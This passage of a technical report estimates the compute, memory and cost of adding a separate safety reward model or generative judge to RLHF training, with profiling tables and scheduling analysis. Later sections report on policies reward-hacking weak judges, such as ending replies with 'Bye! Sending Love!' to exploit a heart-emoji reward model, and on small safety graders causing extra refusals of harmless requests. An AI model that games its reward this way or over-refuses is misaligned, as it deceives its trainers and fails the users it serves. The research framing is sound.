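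Retraining after each round of labels costs more, but not by much. Suppose the labels arrive in ten equal batches, and after each batch the developer retrains from the original checkpoint on everything collected so far. Training then covers 55 batches instead of ten, which takes 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations and costs about $97. With separate models, a new round of safety labels requires retraining only the safety model. In the running example, that takes an eleventh as much data as retraining a pooled model and saves about $16. The developer also doesn't have to recheck the helpfulness scores, which probably matters more than the money saved.

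Some methods keep updating the reward model while the policy trains, which takes more time and memory. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) compared one such method with ordinary training on four A100 GPUs. Updating the reward model on the policy's responses raised the training time from 26 hours to 29 and the peak memory per GPU from 50 GB to 62 GB. Updating two reward models this way would probably roughly double both increases.

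### The reinforcement learning run

The policy in the running example writes 4.096 million responses, which total 3.28 billion tokens with their prompts. The same two rules give the compute for each step.

| Step | Model size | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy writes the responses | 32 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 19% |
| The reference copy reads them | 32 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 19% |
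| One reward model scores them | 8 billion | 0.52 × 10²⁰ | 5% |
| The policy trains on them | 32 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 57% |

The total is 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, and a second 8-billion-parameter reward model that reads every response adds another 0.52 × 10²⁰, or about 5%. If both reward models had 32 billion parameters, like the policy, the second would add about 17%. More generally, with a policy of $P$ parameters and two reward models of $R$ parameters each, the second reward model raises the total by

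$$\frac{R}{5P + R}$$

The 5 comes from dividing the policy's 10 operations per parameter per token (2, 2 and 6 for its three steps) by the reward model's 2. The proportional increase in compute is the same for a run of any length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a run with the same 512 prompts and eight responses per prompt, but 100,000 batches instead of 1,000. The second model would then need a hundred times as much compute, and so would everything else in the run.

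If the developer sends each prompt to only one of the two models, each response gets one score, so the second model adds no scoring operations.

These totals are estimates, and real systems often do extra work. Many run the policy over its own responses again to record their probabilities, which adds 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. Many also save memory by discarding intermediate results during training and recomputing them when needed, which raises training compute from 6 operations per parameter per token to about 8. Both practices make the second reward model a smaller share of the total.

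Choosing how to combine the scores can take far more compute than producing them. Each new weighting of helpfulness against safety requires another full run, and a full run with two reward models takes 22 times as many operations as the second model's scoring. Trying three weightings instead of one adds two full runs, which together take 44 times as many operations as the safety scoring in a single run.

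PPO can also increase the compute needed for a second score. It usually trains a critic, a model that predicts the final reward from a partly written response. DeepSeek-AI's method of comparing responses within a group doesn't need one. A single critic can predict the combined score, but if the developer gives each score its own critic, the second critic has to process every response and train on it. That takes 8 operations per parameter per token on top of the reward model's 2, so the second score takes five times as much compute as it would with a single critic.

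### Why writing takes longer than reading

The policy does about as many operations to write a response as the reference copy does to read it, but writing takes much longer. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to move all the model's weights from its memory to its processing units. Memory bandwidth, the speed of that movement, therefore limits how fast the model can write.

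*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the H800's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second. At 2 bytes per parameter, the policy's weights take up 64 GB, so reading them from memory once takes about 19 milliseconds. In that time the GPU could do 1.9 × 10¹³ operations, but generating one token takes only 6.4 × 10¹⁰, so the GPU would have to write about 295 responses at once to keep its processing units busy. A reward model can keep them busy with a single response, because it receives all 800 tokens at once and can process them together each time the GPU reads the weights.

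In *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a model wrote 1,453 tokens a second with 24 responses in progress, while another wrote only 103 with one response left. Every batch ends with this slowdown because a few responses are much longer than the rest. In a set of a million real conversations, the median response was 378 tokens long, but one in twenty was longer than 1,373.

Generation takes more time per operation than reading or training, so a second reward model accounts for a smaller share of the total time than of the total operations. The next table applies this to the running example, assuming that reading and training run at the same speed per operation and generation is slower by a fixed factor. The last column assumes that the first reward model also has 32 billion parameters.

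| Time per operation in generation, compared with reading | Generation's share of time, with one 8-billion reward model | Time added by a second 8-billion model | Time added by a second 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 19% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 5 times as long | 54% | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| 10 times as long | 70% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

### Measured times

Few published profiles time a scalar reward model separately. *REAL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed one, which times each step of PPO on H100 GPUs. The tests used random text and made every response run to the maximum length, so the results leave out the delays that a few long responses cause. The first column gives times for a layout that the paper's software found when searching for a fast one, and the other two give times for a standard layout. In all three, the models took turns on the same GPUs.

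| Step (seconds) | 70-billion policy, 7-billion reward model, fast layout | Same models, standard layout | 7-billion policy, 7-billion reward model, standard layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 185.1 | 241.8 | 44.2 |
| Reward model | 5.6 | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Reference copy | 35.6 | 63.5 | 7.6 |
| Critic, reading | 5.6 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Critic, training | 20.8 | 35.7 | 24.3 |
| Policy training | 108.0 | 163.4 | 24.7 |
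| Whole step | 383.1 | 546.8 | 122.6 |

The rules of thumb match the measured times well. Training the policy should take three times as long as a reference pass, and it took 2.6 to 3.3 times as long. Generation took 3.8 to 5.8 times as long as the reference pass, although the two need about the same number of operations. The rules are least accurate for the small reward model paired with the large policy. That reward model has about 11% as many parameters as the reference copy but took 16% to 20% as long, perhaps because a small model uses 128 GPUs less efficiently.

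If a second reward model took as long as the first, it would add 1.5%, 2.3% and 6.0% to the three totals. If the second score also had its own critic, the first total would rise by 8.4% instead of 1.5%. The running example, a 32-billion-parameter policy with 8-billion-parameter reward models, falls between these cases, so an increase of 2% to 3% is a reasonable guess.

More recent profiles show generation taking a larger share of the time. In *RLHFSpec* it took more than 68.4%, which leaves less than a third for policy training and the reward, reference and critic models. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can take 70% when responses can be up to 16,000 tokens long. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) measured 80.8% (373 of 462 seconds per step) for a model with 8 billion parameters. That run's rewards came from automatic checks, which took almost no time, so using a reward model would have lowered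 generation's share slightly.

*RELACE* (2026) provides indirect evidence of how long scoring takes. Its method has no reward model that outputs a number, but it includes the same kind of computation, a pass in which a model processes finished responses without generating text. That pass took 6.85 seconds of an 86-second step, or 8%, while generation took 49 seconds.

Generation sometimes takes only about half of the time, or less. Gao and colleagues trained a policy to fix software over many turns, and generation took 54% of each step. Policy training took 23% and setting up the software environments took 15%. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, training took longer than generation for the larger of the two models during the early steps, before responses grew long. A second reward model would add a larger percentage to the time of runs with short responses, which include most ordinary chat training.

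### Memory

A frozen reward model needs 2 bytes of memory per parameter and little else, so each 8-billion-parameter model in the running example takes up 16 GB. Training requires more. In its memory model, *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 bytes per parameter for the optimiser (the part of the program that adjusts the weights), 2 for a working copy of the weights and 2 for the gradients. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model therefore takes 128 GB, plus space for intermediate results. A developer can train two reward models one after the other on the same GPUs, so the second doesn't raise peak memory use.

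During reinforcement learning, several models may share a GPU. RPEG estimates the peak as

$$\text{peak} = \sum_{\text{models}} (\text{memory held throughout}) + \max_{\text{steps}} (\text{temporary memory})$$

Models that share a GPU run one at a time, so their permanent memory use adds up but their temporary memory use doesn't. A second reward model adds to the permanent total if it stays loaded.

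Whether the reward models fit in GPU memory depends on how the developer stores them. Suppose the running example uses 16 GPUs with 80 GB each. RPEG's usual 10% reserve leaves 72 GB per GPU. The developer can put a whole copy of each reward model on every GPU or split each copy across eight GPUs.

| Memory per GPU during policy training | Whole copies | Copies split across eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
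| Policy's optimiser | 24 GB | 24 GB |
| Reference copy, split across eight GPUs | 8 GB | 8 GB |
| Policy's weights and gradients | 12 GB | 12 GB |
| First reward model | 16 GB | 2 GB |
| **Total with one reward model** | **60 GB** | **46 GB** |
| Second reward model | 16 GB | 2 GB |
| **Total with two reward models** | **76 GB** | **48 GB** |

With whole copies, the second model takes the total past 72 GB before counting intermediate results, for which *RAST* (2025) allows 12 to 25 GB per GPU. With split copies, both models fit easily, but the GPUs have to exchange partial results during scoring, which takes some time. The reward models also take up memory that the policy could use during generation for its key-value cache, which stores data about the text so far. A smaller cache means the policy generates fewer responses at once, which slows generation.

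A developer who is short of memory can load each reward model only when needed. Gao and colleagues measured how long sending a model's weights from one group of machines to another took. An 8-billion-parameter model took 5.5 seconds over a fast network and 6.9 seconds over an ordinary one. A 32-billion-parameter model took 9.4 seconds over the fast network and 29.6 over the ordinary one. Loading from the same machine's main memory may be quicker.

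These delays are small compared with a step that lasts several minutes, but they can exceed the time spent scoring. If the running example used 64 GPUs, and generation took ten times as long per operation as reading, each step would last about 117 seconds. The second reward model would need only 2 seconds to score the batch, so a 5.5-second load would take more than twice as long as the scoring. Wu and colleagues warn that loading can become a bottleneck when a system discards prompts whose responses all score alike and generates replacements. Each round of replacements may require loading the policy and the reward models again, and four such rounds in a step would mean 22 seconds of loading for the second reward model alone.

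The other option is to give the second model its own GPUs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that runs reward models on a separate cluster, so developers can add several without using any of the memory that policy training needs. The drawback is that the extra GPUs can be idle most of the time. In the 64-GPU example, adding eight GPUs for the safety model would increase the GPU count by 12.5%, but they would be busy for only about 16 seconds of each 117-second step. Over the whole run they would cost about $780, compared with $109 for the computation they do.

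Gao and colleagues measured an even lower rate of use. They reserved four of their 32 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and those GPUs were busy only 7.4% of the time on average. When they moved the scoring to a shared service that assigns GPUs on demand, the rate of use rose from 6% to 88%. A developer with access to such a service pays for little more than the computation the second model performs. Without one, an extra reward model can cost several times as much as that computation alone.

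### Scoring in parallel

Two reward models can score the same response at the same time, because neither needs the other's score. Whether this saves time depends on the GPUs. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the work that the two models have to do, in GPU-seconds, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the number of GPUs for each. If the models run side by side on separate GPUs, scoring takes as long as the slower one:

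$$t_{\text{separate}} = \max\left(\frac{W_1}{g_1}, \frac{W_2}{g_2}\right)$$

If they take turns on all the GPUs, the times add up, but each model has more GPUs to use:

$$t_{\text{shared}} = \frac{W_1 + W_2}{g_1 + g_2}$$

Loading delays aside, running the models in parallel on separate GPUs is never faster than having them take turns on all the GPUs, and it is equally fast only when the developer divides the GPUs in proportion to the work. For example, Han and colleagues used a helpfulness model with 70 billion parameters and a safety model with 8 billion. If both score every response and each has eight of 16 GPUs, the safety model finishes in about a ninth of the time the helpfulness model needs, and scoring takes 1.8 times as long as it would if the models took turns. With 14 GPUs for the helpfulness model and two for the safety model, the difference almost disappears. Running the models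 in parallel therefore helps mainly when it avoids loading delays or uses GPUs that would otherwise be idle.

*RLHFless* (2026) describes the same trade-off for all the models in the training loop. GPUs often sit idle when the models run on separate ones, while models that share GPUs can run out of memory, lose time to switching or slow each other down.

GPUs often sit idle near the end of generation, when only a few long responses are unfinished. A system can use that time to score the finished responses. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and starts scoring each response while the policy is still generating it. The reward model receives the response in chunks of a few hundred tokens and processes one chunk while the policy generates the next. It outputs a score only after the last chunk, and the score is the same as if it had processed the whole response at once. Together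 with a method for carrying unfinished responses over to the next step, this made training 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast. The experiments used seven GPUs for the policy and one for the reward model, so a second reward model with its own GPU would have required a ninth.

Running the reference copy in parallel can also keep a second reward model from adding time to the step. In the running example, the reference copy has four times as many parameters as a reward model and takes about four times as long to read the same batch on the same number of GPUs. If the reference copy and the two reward models run side by side on equal groups of GPUs, both scores are ready well before the reference copy finishes. A 32-billion-parameter safety model would finish at about the same time as the reference copy. A larger one would delay the policy update, which can't start until every score for the batch is ready.

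## Compute for reward models that write out a judgement

A second scalar reward model adds only 2% to 3% to the time in the running example, because it scores text without generating any. A generative reward model, or judge, generates text on every call, which takes much longer.

In the running example, the policy writes 600 tokens per response, or 2.46 billion over the whole run. A judge that writes 500 tokens about each response produces 2.05 billion, 83% as many as the policy. Two such judges produce 4.1 billion.

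Developers of some large models already spend this compute. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, both released in 2026, among the models trained with generative reward models. The list doesn't distinguish helpfulness from safety, so it doesn't show whether either developer uses one judge or two.

### What a second judge adds

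Suppose the judge's instructions take up 600 tokens, the same allowance as in the earlier estimate for AI labels. The judge then reads 1,400 tokens per response and writes 500. The time it needs is roughly proportional to

$$R\,(T_{\text{read}} + k\,T_{\text{write}})$$

where $R$ is its number of parameters and $k$ is how many times as long an operation takes in generation as in reading. If $k$ is 5, the judge takes 4.9 times as long as a scalar model of the same size. If $k$ is 10, it takes 8 times as long.

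The next table shows how much time a second reward model adds to the running example. In each column, both reward models are the same type and size.

| $k$ | Second scalar model, 8 billion | Second judge, 8 billion | Second judge, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 10.6% | 32% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 11.9% | 35% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 12.5% | 36% |

Slower generation slows both the policy and a second judge, so the judge's share of the run rises slightly, while a scalar model's share falls.

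At the GPU price assumed earlier, the second 8-billion-parameter judge costs between $540 and $880 for the run, and a 32-billion-parameter judge costs between $2,200 and $3,500. The scalar model costs about $110. Even the large judge costs far less than the $75,000 for expert safety labels, but a developer pays for the judge again in every run.

Compute rises quickly as judgements get longer. If the 8-billion-parameter judges wrote 2,000 tokens per response instead of 500, the second judge would increase compute by 28% to 32%.

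A judge also needs memory for its key-value cache while it writes. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, this cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, so writing 100 judgements of 1,900 tokens each at the same time takes 25 GB, compared with 16 GB for the weights.

### What the extra compute buys

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects published comparisons of scalar and generative reward models. In one, the scalar model scored 1,000 samples in 18.7 seconds and the generative model took 92.5 seconds, almost exactly the ratio the formula gives for $k = 5$. In another, the generative model wrote thousands of tokens and took over 10 seconds per task, while the scalar model took less than 0.1 seconds. RM-R1, a widely used judge, wrote about 900 tokens per judgement on one benchmark and 1,100 on another, so the assumption of 500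 tokens is fairly low.

The same survey found that generative models were usually better at choosing the best of several answers when both types started from the same base model. For example, accuracy rose from about 64% to 73% on a set of physics questions and from 53.0% to 56.1% on a broad test of knowledge. The tests covered maths, science, code and general knowledge, so they provide little evidence about judging harmful requests.

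The advantage seems to depend on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested its own judge, RM-NLHF, alongside RM-R1 and several scalar models. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of comparisons.

| Reward model | 7 or 8 billion | 32 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF, generative | 63.4% | 73.0% | |
| RM-R1, generative | 57.6% | 70.4% | |
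| Best scalar model tested at that size | 68.7% | | 71.8% |

(The paper gives 64.8% for the small RM-NLHF model, but its seven scores average 63.4%.)

The small judges were less accurate than a scalar model of about the same size, despite using several times as much compute to run. The 32-billion-parameter RM-NLHF beat even the 70-billion-parameter scalar model, but only by about a point. The models differ in base model and training data, so size and type don't explain all of these gaps. Still, a developer who shrinks a judge to save compute may lose the accuracy that justified using one.

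A mixture-of-experts judge reduces computation, but not memory, by using only some of its weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Zhao and colleagues used as a judge, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. It needs roughly as many operations as a 3-billion-parameter model, but its weights still take up 60 GB.

### Training the judge

A developer can use an existing language model as a judge without training it. Training a judge by reinforcement learning takes much more compute than training a scalar reward model, because the judge has to write many judgements and learn from the ones that are correct.

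In the running example, suppose an 8-billion-parameter judge writes eight 500-token judgements for each of the 110,000 comparisons, and reads 2,000 tokens for each judgement. Generating the judgements, running a reference copy and updating the weights take about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, 21 times as many as one pass of scalar training. That costs about $370, or around $500 if generation takes ten times as long per operation, which is still far less than the labels cost.

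Wang and colleagues timed this kind of training in their study of human feedback. Their judge reads two responses, writes a critique and picks the better one. Because there are only two possible answers, a judge can pick correctly for bad reasons. When leading models picked correctly, their critiques were flawed 20% to 30% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore gave extra reward for critiques that resembled human critiques. A language model measured the resemblance, and a small reward model learned to predict it for comparisons that had no human critique.

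| Seconds per training step | 7-billion judge | 32-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the correct choice only | 156 | 655 |
| Reward for critiques too, one stage after another | 289 | 874 |
| Reward for critiques too, overlapped with generation | 196 | 766 |

Generation alone took 95 seconds for the smaller judge and 376 for the larger. Overlapping cut the added time from 85% to 26% for the smaller judge and from 33% to 17% for the larger. For this added time, the smaller judge's average accuracy rose by about 2 points. These times are for training the judge, which happens once per judge, whereas scoring is repeated in every policy run.

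### Keeping the GPUs busy

The share of a run's time spent on judging depends on the judge and on how the system schedules it. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge on 32 H800 GPUs. Generation took 71% of the time in each step, judging 7% and training 22%. A second judge that ran after the first and took as long would make each step about 7% longer.

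RollPacker has the judge score finished responses while the policy writes the rest, because response lengths varied widely. Three quarters were no longer than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. On a mix of maths, code and question answering, overlapping scoring with generation made training 1.48 times as fast for a 7-billion-parameter policy and 1.18 times as fast for a 32-billion-parameter one, whose responses could be four times as long. Judging probably accounts for only part of this speedup, since removing it from the profile above would make a step only 1.08 times as fast. The mix also included slow tests of generated code, and RollPacker had already shortened generation by postponing the longest responses.

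When Gao and colleagues reserved GPUs for the RollPacker judge, the judge used an average of only 22.6% of their processing capacity. A second judge of that size could probably share those GPUs, since two sets of weights would take up 28 GB of an H800's 80 GB. Gao and colleagues used the hardware better by running the judge and the policy on the same GPUs at the same time. To make room, they kept at least half of the judge's weights in ordinary memory for the longest responses and loaded each layer when the GPU needed it.

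Zhao and colleagues studied much longer judgements. Their policies could write up to 15,000 tokens on a maths problem and their judges up to 20,000. The team first ran generation, judging and training on separate GPUs and tuned the split for speed.

| Policy | Judge | GPUs for generation | GPUs for judging | GPUs for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9 billion | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 12 | 12 | 8 |
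| 32 billion | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 72 billion | 122 billion, 10 billion active | 32 | 32 | 64 |

In all four cases, judging needed as many GPUs as generation. To keep up, a second judge with the same workload would need as many GPUs as the first, or 25% more in total in three cases and 37.5% more in the other.

A fixed split of GPUs between generating and judging wastes capacity, because there are no responses to judge at the start of a step and few left to generate near the end. Zhao and colleagues' system, PivotRL, keeps a copy of every model in the machines' main memory, so any GPU can drop one model and load another. Loading takes from about 1 second for the smallest model to 9 seconds for the largest. A planner switches GPUs only if it estimates that the extra tokens produced over the next minute would exceed those lost during the switch.

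PivotRL processed 1.50 to 1.95 times as many tokens per second as a system with separate groups of GPUs, and 1.81 to 2.05 times as many as a system in which all the models took turns on shared GPUs. Part of the gain over the shared system arises because PivotRL can train on responses from a policy up to two versions old, which lets its stages overlap, while the shared system runs its stages one after another. A much simpler rule, which split idle training GPUs evenly between generation and judging, achieved about half of PivotRL's improvement over separate groups in the two cases where Zhao and colleagues tried it.

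The experiments used a single judge throughout. With two, each judge's workload would rise and fall separately, so a fixed split of GPUs would probably waste more capacity and moving GPUs would help more. But the planner would also have more models to choose between, and loading would take several seconds each time a GPU moved from one judge to the other.

### Two judges, or one with two sets of instructions

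Because a judge can take its objective from its instructions, the developer has three ways to get a helpfulness score and a safety score for the same response:

- train a specialised judge for each
- call one judge twice, with different instructions
- call one judge once and ask for both scores

Calling one judge twice takes half the memory for weights that two judges would, and avoids loading delays. Unlike a pooled scalar model, the judge doesn't have to infer from the prompt which standard to apply. But it still writes two judgements, so the amount of writing doesn't fall.

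It can reduce reading. A later call can reuse the key-value cache from an earlier one if the two calls begin with exactly the same text. The developer can choose what goes first. Suppose each of $c$ sets of instructions has $I$ tokens, and the prompt and response have $T$ tokens together. If the response comes first, the judge reads it once and then each set of instructions. If the instructions come first, the judge reads them once for the whole run and then reads each response $c$ times. The tokens read per response are

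$$T + cI \quad \text{(response first)}, \qquad cT \quad \text{(instructions first)}$$

Suppose a judge applies two sets of instructions, of 600 tokens each, to a prompt and response totalling 800 tokens. Without reuse, it would read 2,800 tokens. Putting the response first reduces this to 2,000, and putting the instructions first reduces it to 1,600. Two specialised judges can also reuse their own instructions, but they can't share a cache, because different weights produce different features.

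The table shows this calculation for judges with 8 billion parameters. The last column assumes that generation takes ten times as long per operation as reading.

| Arrangement | Weights | Tokens read | Tokens written | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialised judges, no reuse | 32 GB | 2,800 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Two specialised judges, instructions reused | 32 GB | 1,600 | 1,000 | 91% |
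| One judge called twice, instructions reused | 16 GB | 1,600 | 1,000 | 91% |
| One call, a full judgement on each objective | 16 GB | 800 | 1,000 | 84% |
| One call, 500 tokens covering both | 16 GB | 800 | 500 | 45% |

Only the last arrangement saves much time, because only it halves the writing. It may also be the least reliable, because a judge that has just explained why a response is dangerous may give it a lower helpfulness score, even if it is instructed to score the two independently. The single judge in the Beam report avoids this by giving one overall verdict, but the developer then has no separate scores to adjust.

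Putting the objective in the instructions also makes a judge easier to share between training runs. Zhao and colleagues argue that a shared scoring service suits generative judges poorly, because each run tends to need its own criteria and these change often. This is a strong objection to sharing specialised judges, but a run can change a general judge's criteria just by sending it different instructions.

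### One call per criterion

Some developers divide a judgement much further, using a rubric of many criteria for each prompt. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, trained a 14-billion-parameter policy to answer questions about the heart. Their rubrics add points for useful content and deduct them for harmful content, so they cover both helpfulness and safety. A judge model with about 120 billion parameters decided whether each response met each criterion and gave a short reason.

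Each step had one question and six responses, and rubrics had between 4 and 25 criteria, so a step needed 24 to 150 calls. A run of 1,000 steps took about 26 hours, most of it spent on judging rather than updating the policy, even though Ahmadi and colleagues used a hosted service chosen for its speed.

They also tried two scoring methods from an earlier paper, *Rubrics as Rewards*. One calls the judge separately for each criterion and adds up the results with fixed weights. The other gives the judge the whole rubric in one call and asks for one overall score. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting policies on 500 questions.

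| Reward | Calls per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 36.2% |
| Fixed weights | One per criterion | 39.6% |
| Overall score | One | 41.2% |
| Hybrid, with a bonus for a perfect response | One per criterion | 49.8% |
| Complexity, with a bonus for longer rubrics | One per criterion | 50.2% |

The one-call policy was slightly more accurate than the fixed-weight policy, which used separate calls, but the difference is well within the margin of error of about 4 points on each figure. Two other formulas based on separate calls did much better than both, by margins too large to be chance.

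The bonus for longer rubrics can't have strengthened learning on hard questions, although Ahmadi and colleagues expected it to and partly credit it for the gain. It multiplies all six rewards for a question by the same number, which cancels out when their training method divides those rewards by their standard deviation. The hybrid formula also did about as well without such a bonus. The gain more likely comes from how the formulas weigh the criteria, so separate calls seem to be worth the compute only when the developer combines the answers well.

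This experiment doesn't settle the question for helpfulness and safety. The single call returned one overall number, not a score for each objective. The same model also graded the final test one criterion at a time, which may have favoured policies trained with that kind of grading. For a few dollars, a developer could compare one call with two on the 3,000 test pairs proposed earlier.

Reusing text saves much more when there are many short criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of 50 tokens each and the judge writes 50 tokens about each one. Without reuse, the judge reads 8,500 tokens per response. Putting the prompt and response first and reusing them reduces this to 1,300 tokens and the total time by about 53% at $k = 10$. The instructions should come last here because they are much shorter than the response.

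### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

Many judges are trained to compare two responses, but training a policy requires a score for each one. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model with 3 billion parameters on the same preference data. The generative model was much better at picking the preferred response, but most of its advantage disappeared when they used it to train a policy. To score each response, they had the model compare it with a reference response and took the probability the model gave to "this response is better". After a judge has written out its reasoning, that probability is often a poor measure of how much better the response is.

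Their remedy is to rank the responses and base each score on how many comparisons the response wins. This raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 35.8% to 41.3%. It also needs more calls. For eight responses to one prompt, the numbers are:

| Method | Calls per objective | Tokens written at 500 per call |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | 8 | 4,000 |
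| Compare each with one fixed response | 8 | 4,000 |
| Double-elimination tournament | 14 or 15 | 7,000 or 7,500 |
| Compare every pair | 28 | 14,000 |

The policy writes 4,800 tokens for those eight responses. Comparing every pair for both helpfulness and safety would take 56 calls and 28,000 tokens, nearly six times as many tokens as the policy writes. Repeating each comparison three times for a majority vote would triple that. *RRC* therefore also includes a cheaper version that compares each response with a few fixed ones. With one fixed response per prompt, two objectives need 16 calls, the same number as scoring each response alone, although each call has to read a second response.

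## Keeping separate scores at lower cost

In the running example, a second scalar reward model that reads every response costs about $110 per run and takes up 16 GB of GPU memory. The labels cost far more, but the model's cost and memory use grow with its size, and some developers may not have 16 GB to spare. The methods below reduce the money or memory needed to keep two scores, usually by giving up some accuracy or by leaving some responses with only one score.

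### A smaller safety model

Han and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter safety model with a policy and a helpfulness model of 70 billion parameters each. The safety model takes up 16 GB, while a 70-billion-parameter one would have needed 140 GB. If both reward models scored every response, the smaller safety model would add 1.9% to the compute of such a run, compared with 16.7% for the larger one.

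Small models can be surprisingly good at recognising unsafe text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes safety classifiers in three sizes from the developers of the Qwen models. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine how much of the unsafe text a classifier catches with how often its warnings are right. A perfect score is 100. The costs are for a scalar model of the same size in the running example. (Qwen3Guard writes a short verdict, so it would cost slightly more.)

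| Size | Cost per run | Weights | English responses | English prompts | Prompts in 40 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | $110 | 16 GB | 83.9 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| 4 billion | $55 | 8 GB | 83.7 | 89.3 | 81.6 |
| 0.6 billion | $8 | 1.2 GB | 82.0 | 88.1 | 74.8 |

On English responses, the smallest model is less than 2 points behind the largest while costing about a thirteenth as much to run. It does much worse across many languages, so a developer with users around the world would lose more by choosing it.

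Size matters more when the safety model has to judge finer points than whether a response is safe. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it apologised or criticised the user, and added a weighted sum of the answers to the score from a helpfulness model. Accuracy on these questions rose with the size of the grading model, from 44% for the smallest of four to 68%, 75% and 94%. Policies trained with small graders were about as safe as the others, but they refused more harmless requests. A developer who tests only for safety could therefore miss the extra refusals that a weak safety model causes.

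Accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't measure how reliable a reward model remains during training, when the policy may find responses that the reward model wrongly accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge. A panel of three stronger models checked the judge's verdicts. As training went on, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the judge newly counted as met. This share grew at a similar rate for all three policies, so a larger policy doesn't necessarily exploit a weak judge faster, at least in this size range.

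The amount of training data may matter as much as model size. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reward hacking was more apparent when the reward model had learned from less data. A safety model trained on 10,000 comparisons could have this problem however large it is.

Han and colleagues saw a policy exploit one of their small reward models, the 8-billion-parameter model of heart-emoji reactions rather than the safety model. The heart-emoji model gave high scores to warm goodbyes, and the policy could learn to end its responses with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often react with a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a larger model trained on the same reactions might have had the same weakness.

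These results don't establish a minimum size for a safety model, but a developer can check whether the policy is exploiting a small one by scoring a random 1% of the responses with a larger one. In the running example, this would cost about $10 with a 70-billion-parameter safety model. If the small model's scores keep rising while the large model's stay flat or fall, the policy is probably exploiting the small model.

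### Running only the necessary model

The rule that turns two scores into one reward determines which models have to run. Adding the scores requires both models for every response. For Llama 2, Meta used a rule that chooses between the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag, or if } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

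The safety model has to score every response under this rule, because even on an untagged prompt the developer needs to know whether $R_s$ is below 0.15. The helpfulness score is unnecessary for tagged prompts and for any response below the threshold. To avoid computing it unnecessarily, the developer has to run the safety model first instead of running both models at once.

*DeepSeek-R1* goes further by assigning each prompt to either a helpfulness or a safety reward model, so each response needs only one of the two. The reinforcement learning data included 66,000 helpfulness questions and 12,000 safety questions, so about 15% went to the safety model. The helpfulness model has the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1 plus a reward head, and skipping a model that large saves much more than $110.

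The table applies these rules to the running example. It assumes that 15% of prompts are safety prompts and that 2% of responses to the other prompts fall below Meta's threshold.

| Rule | Helpfulness model scores | Safety model scores | Cost with two 8-billion models | Cost with a 0.6-billion safety model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 100% | 100% | $220 | $118 |
| Llama 2 | 83% | 100% | $202 | $100 |
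| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 15% | $110 | $95 |

Meta's rule saves little compute when the models are the same size, because the safety model still scores every answer. With a small safety model, the rule uses only slightly more compute than assigning each prompt to one model. It also checks the safety of answers to ordinary prompts, which DeepSeek's method doesn't do. None of these rules saves memory unless the developer unloads a model when it isn't in use.

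A small change to a scoring rule can change which models have to run. The Qwen3Guard developers trained a policy with the helpfulness score limited to at most −10 for an unsafe response and −5 for a refusal. The safety and helpfulness models both still have to run, because a very poor response may score below the limit. If every unsafe response got exactly −10, the developers could skip the helpfulness model for those responses, but the policy would no longer learn which unsafe responses were worse.

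#### When unsafe responses pass the threshold

Threshold rules depend heavily on the accuracy of the safety model. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. On untagged prompts, the unsafe responses it missed would get a helpfulness score, which could be high for a detailed, dangerous answer.

The risk grows when the developer samples many responses and trains on the best. Suppose 10% of the responses to an untagged prompt are unsafe and 45% of those pass, so 4.5% of all responses are unsafe but accepted. The chance of getting at least one among $n$ responses is

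$$1 - 0.955^n$$

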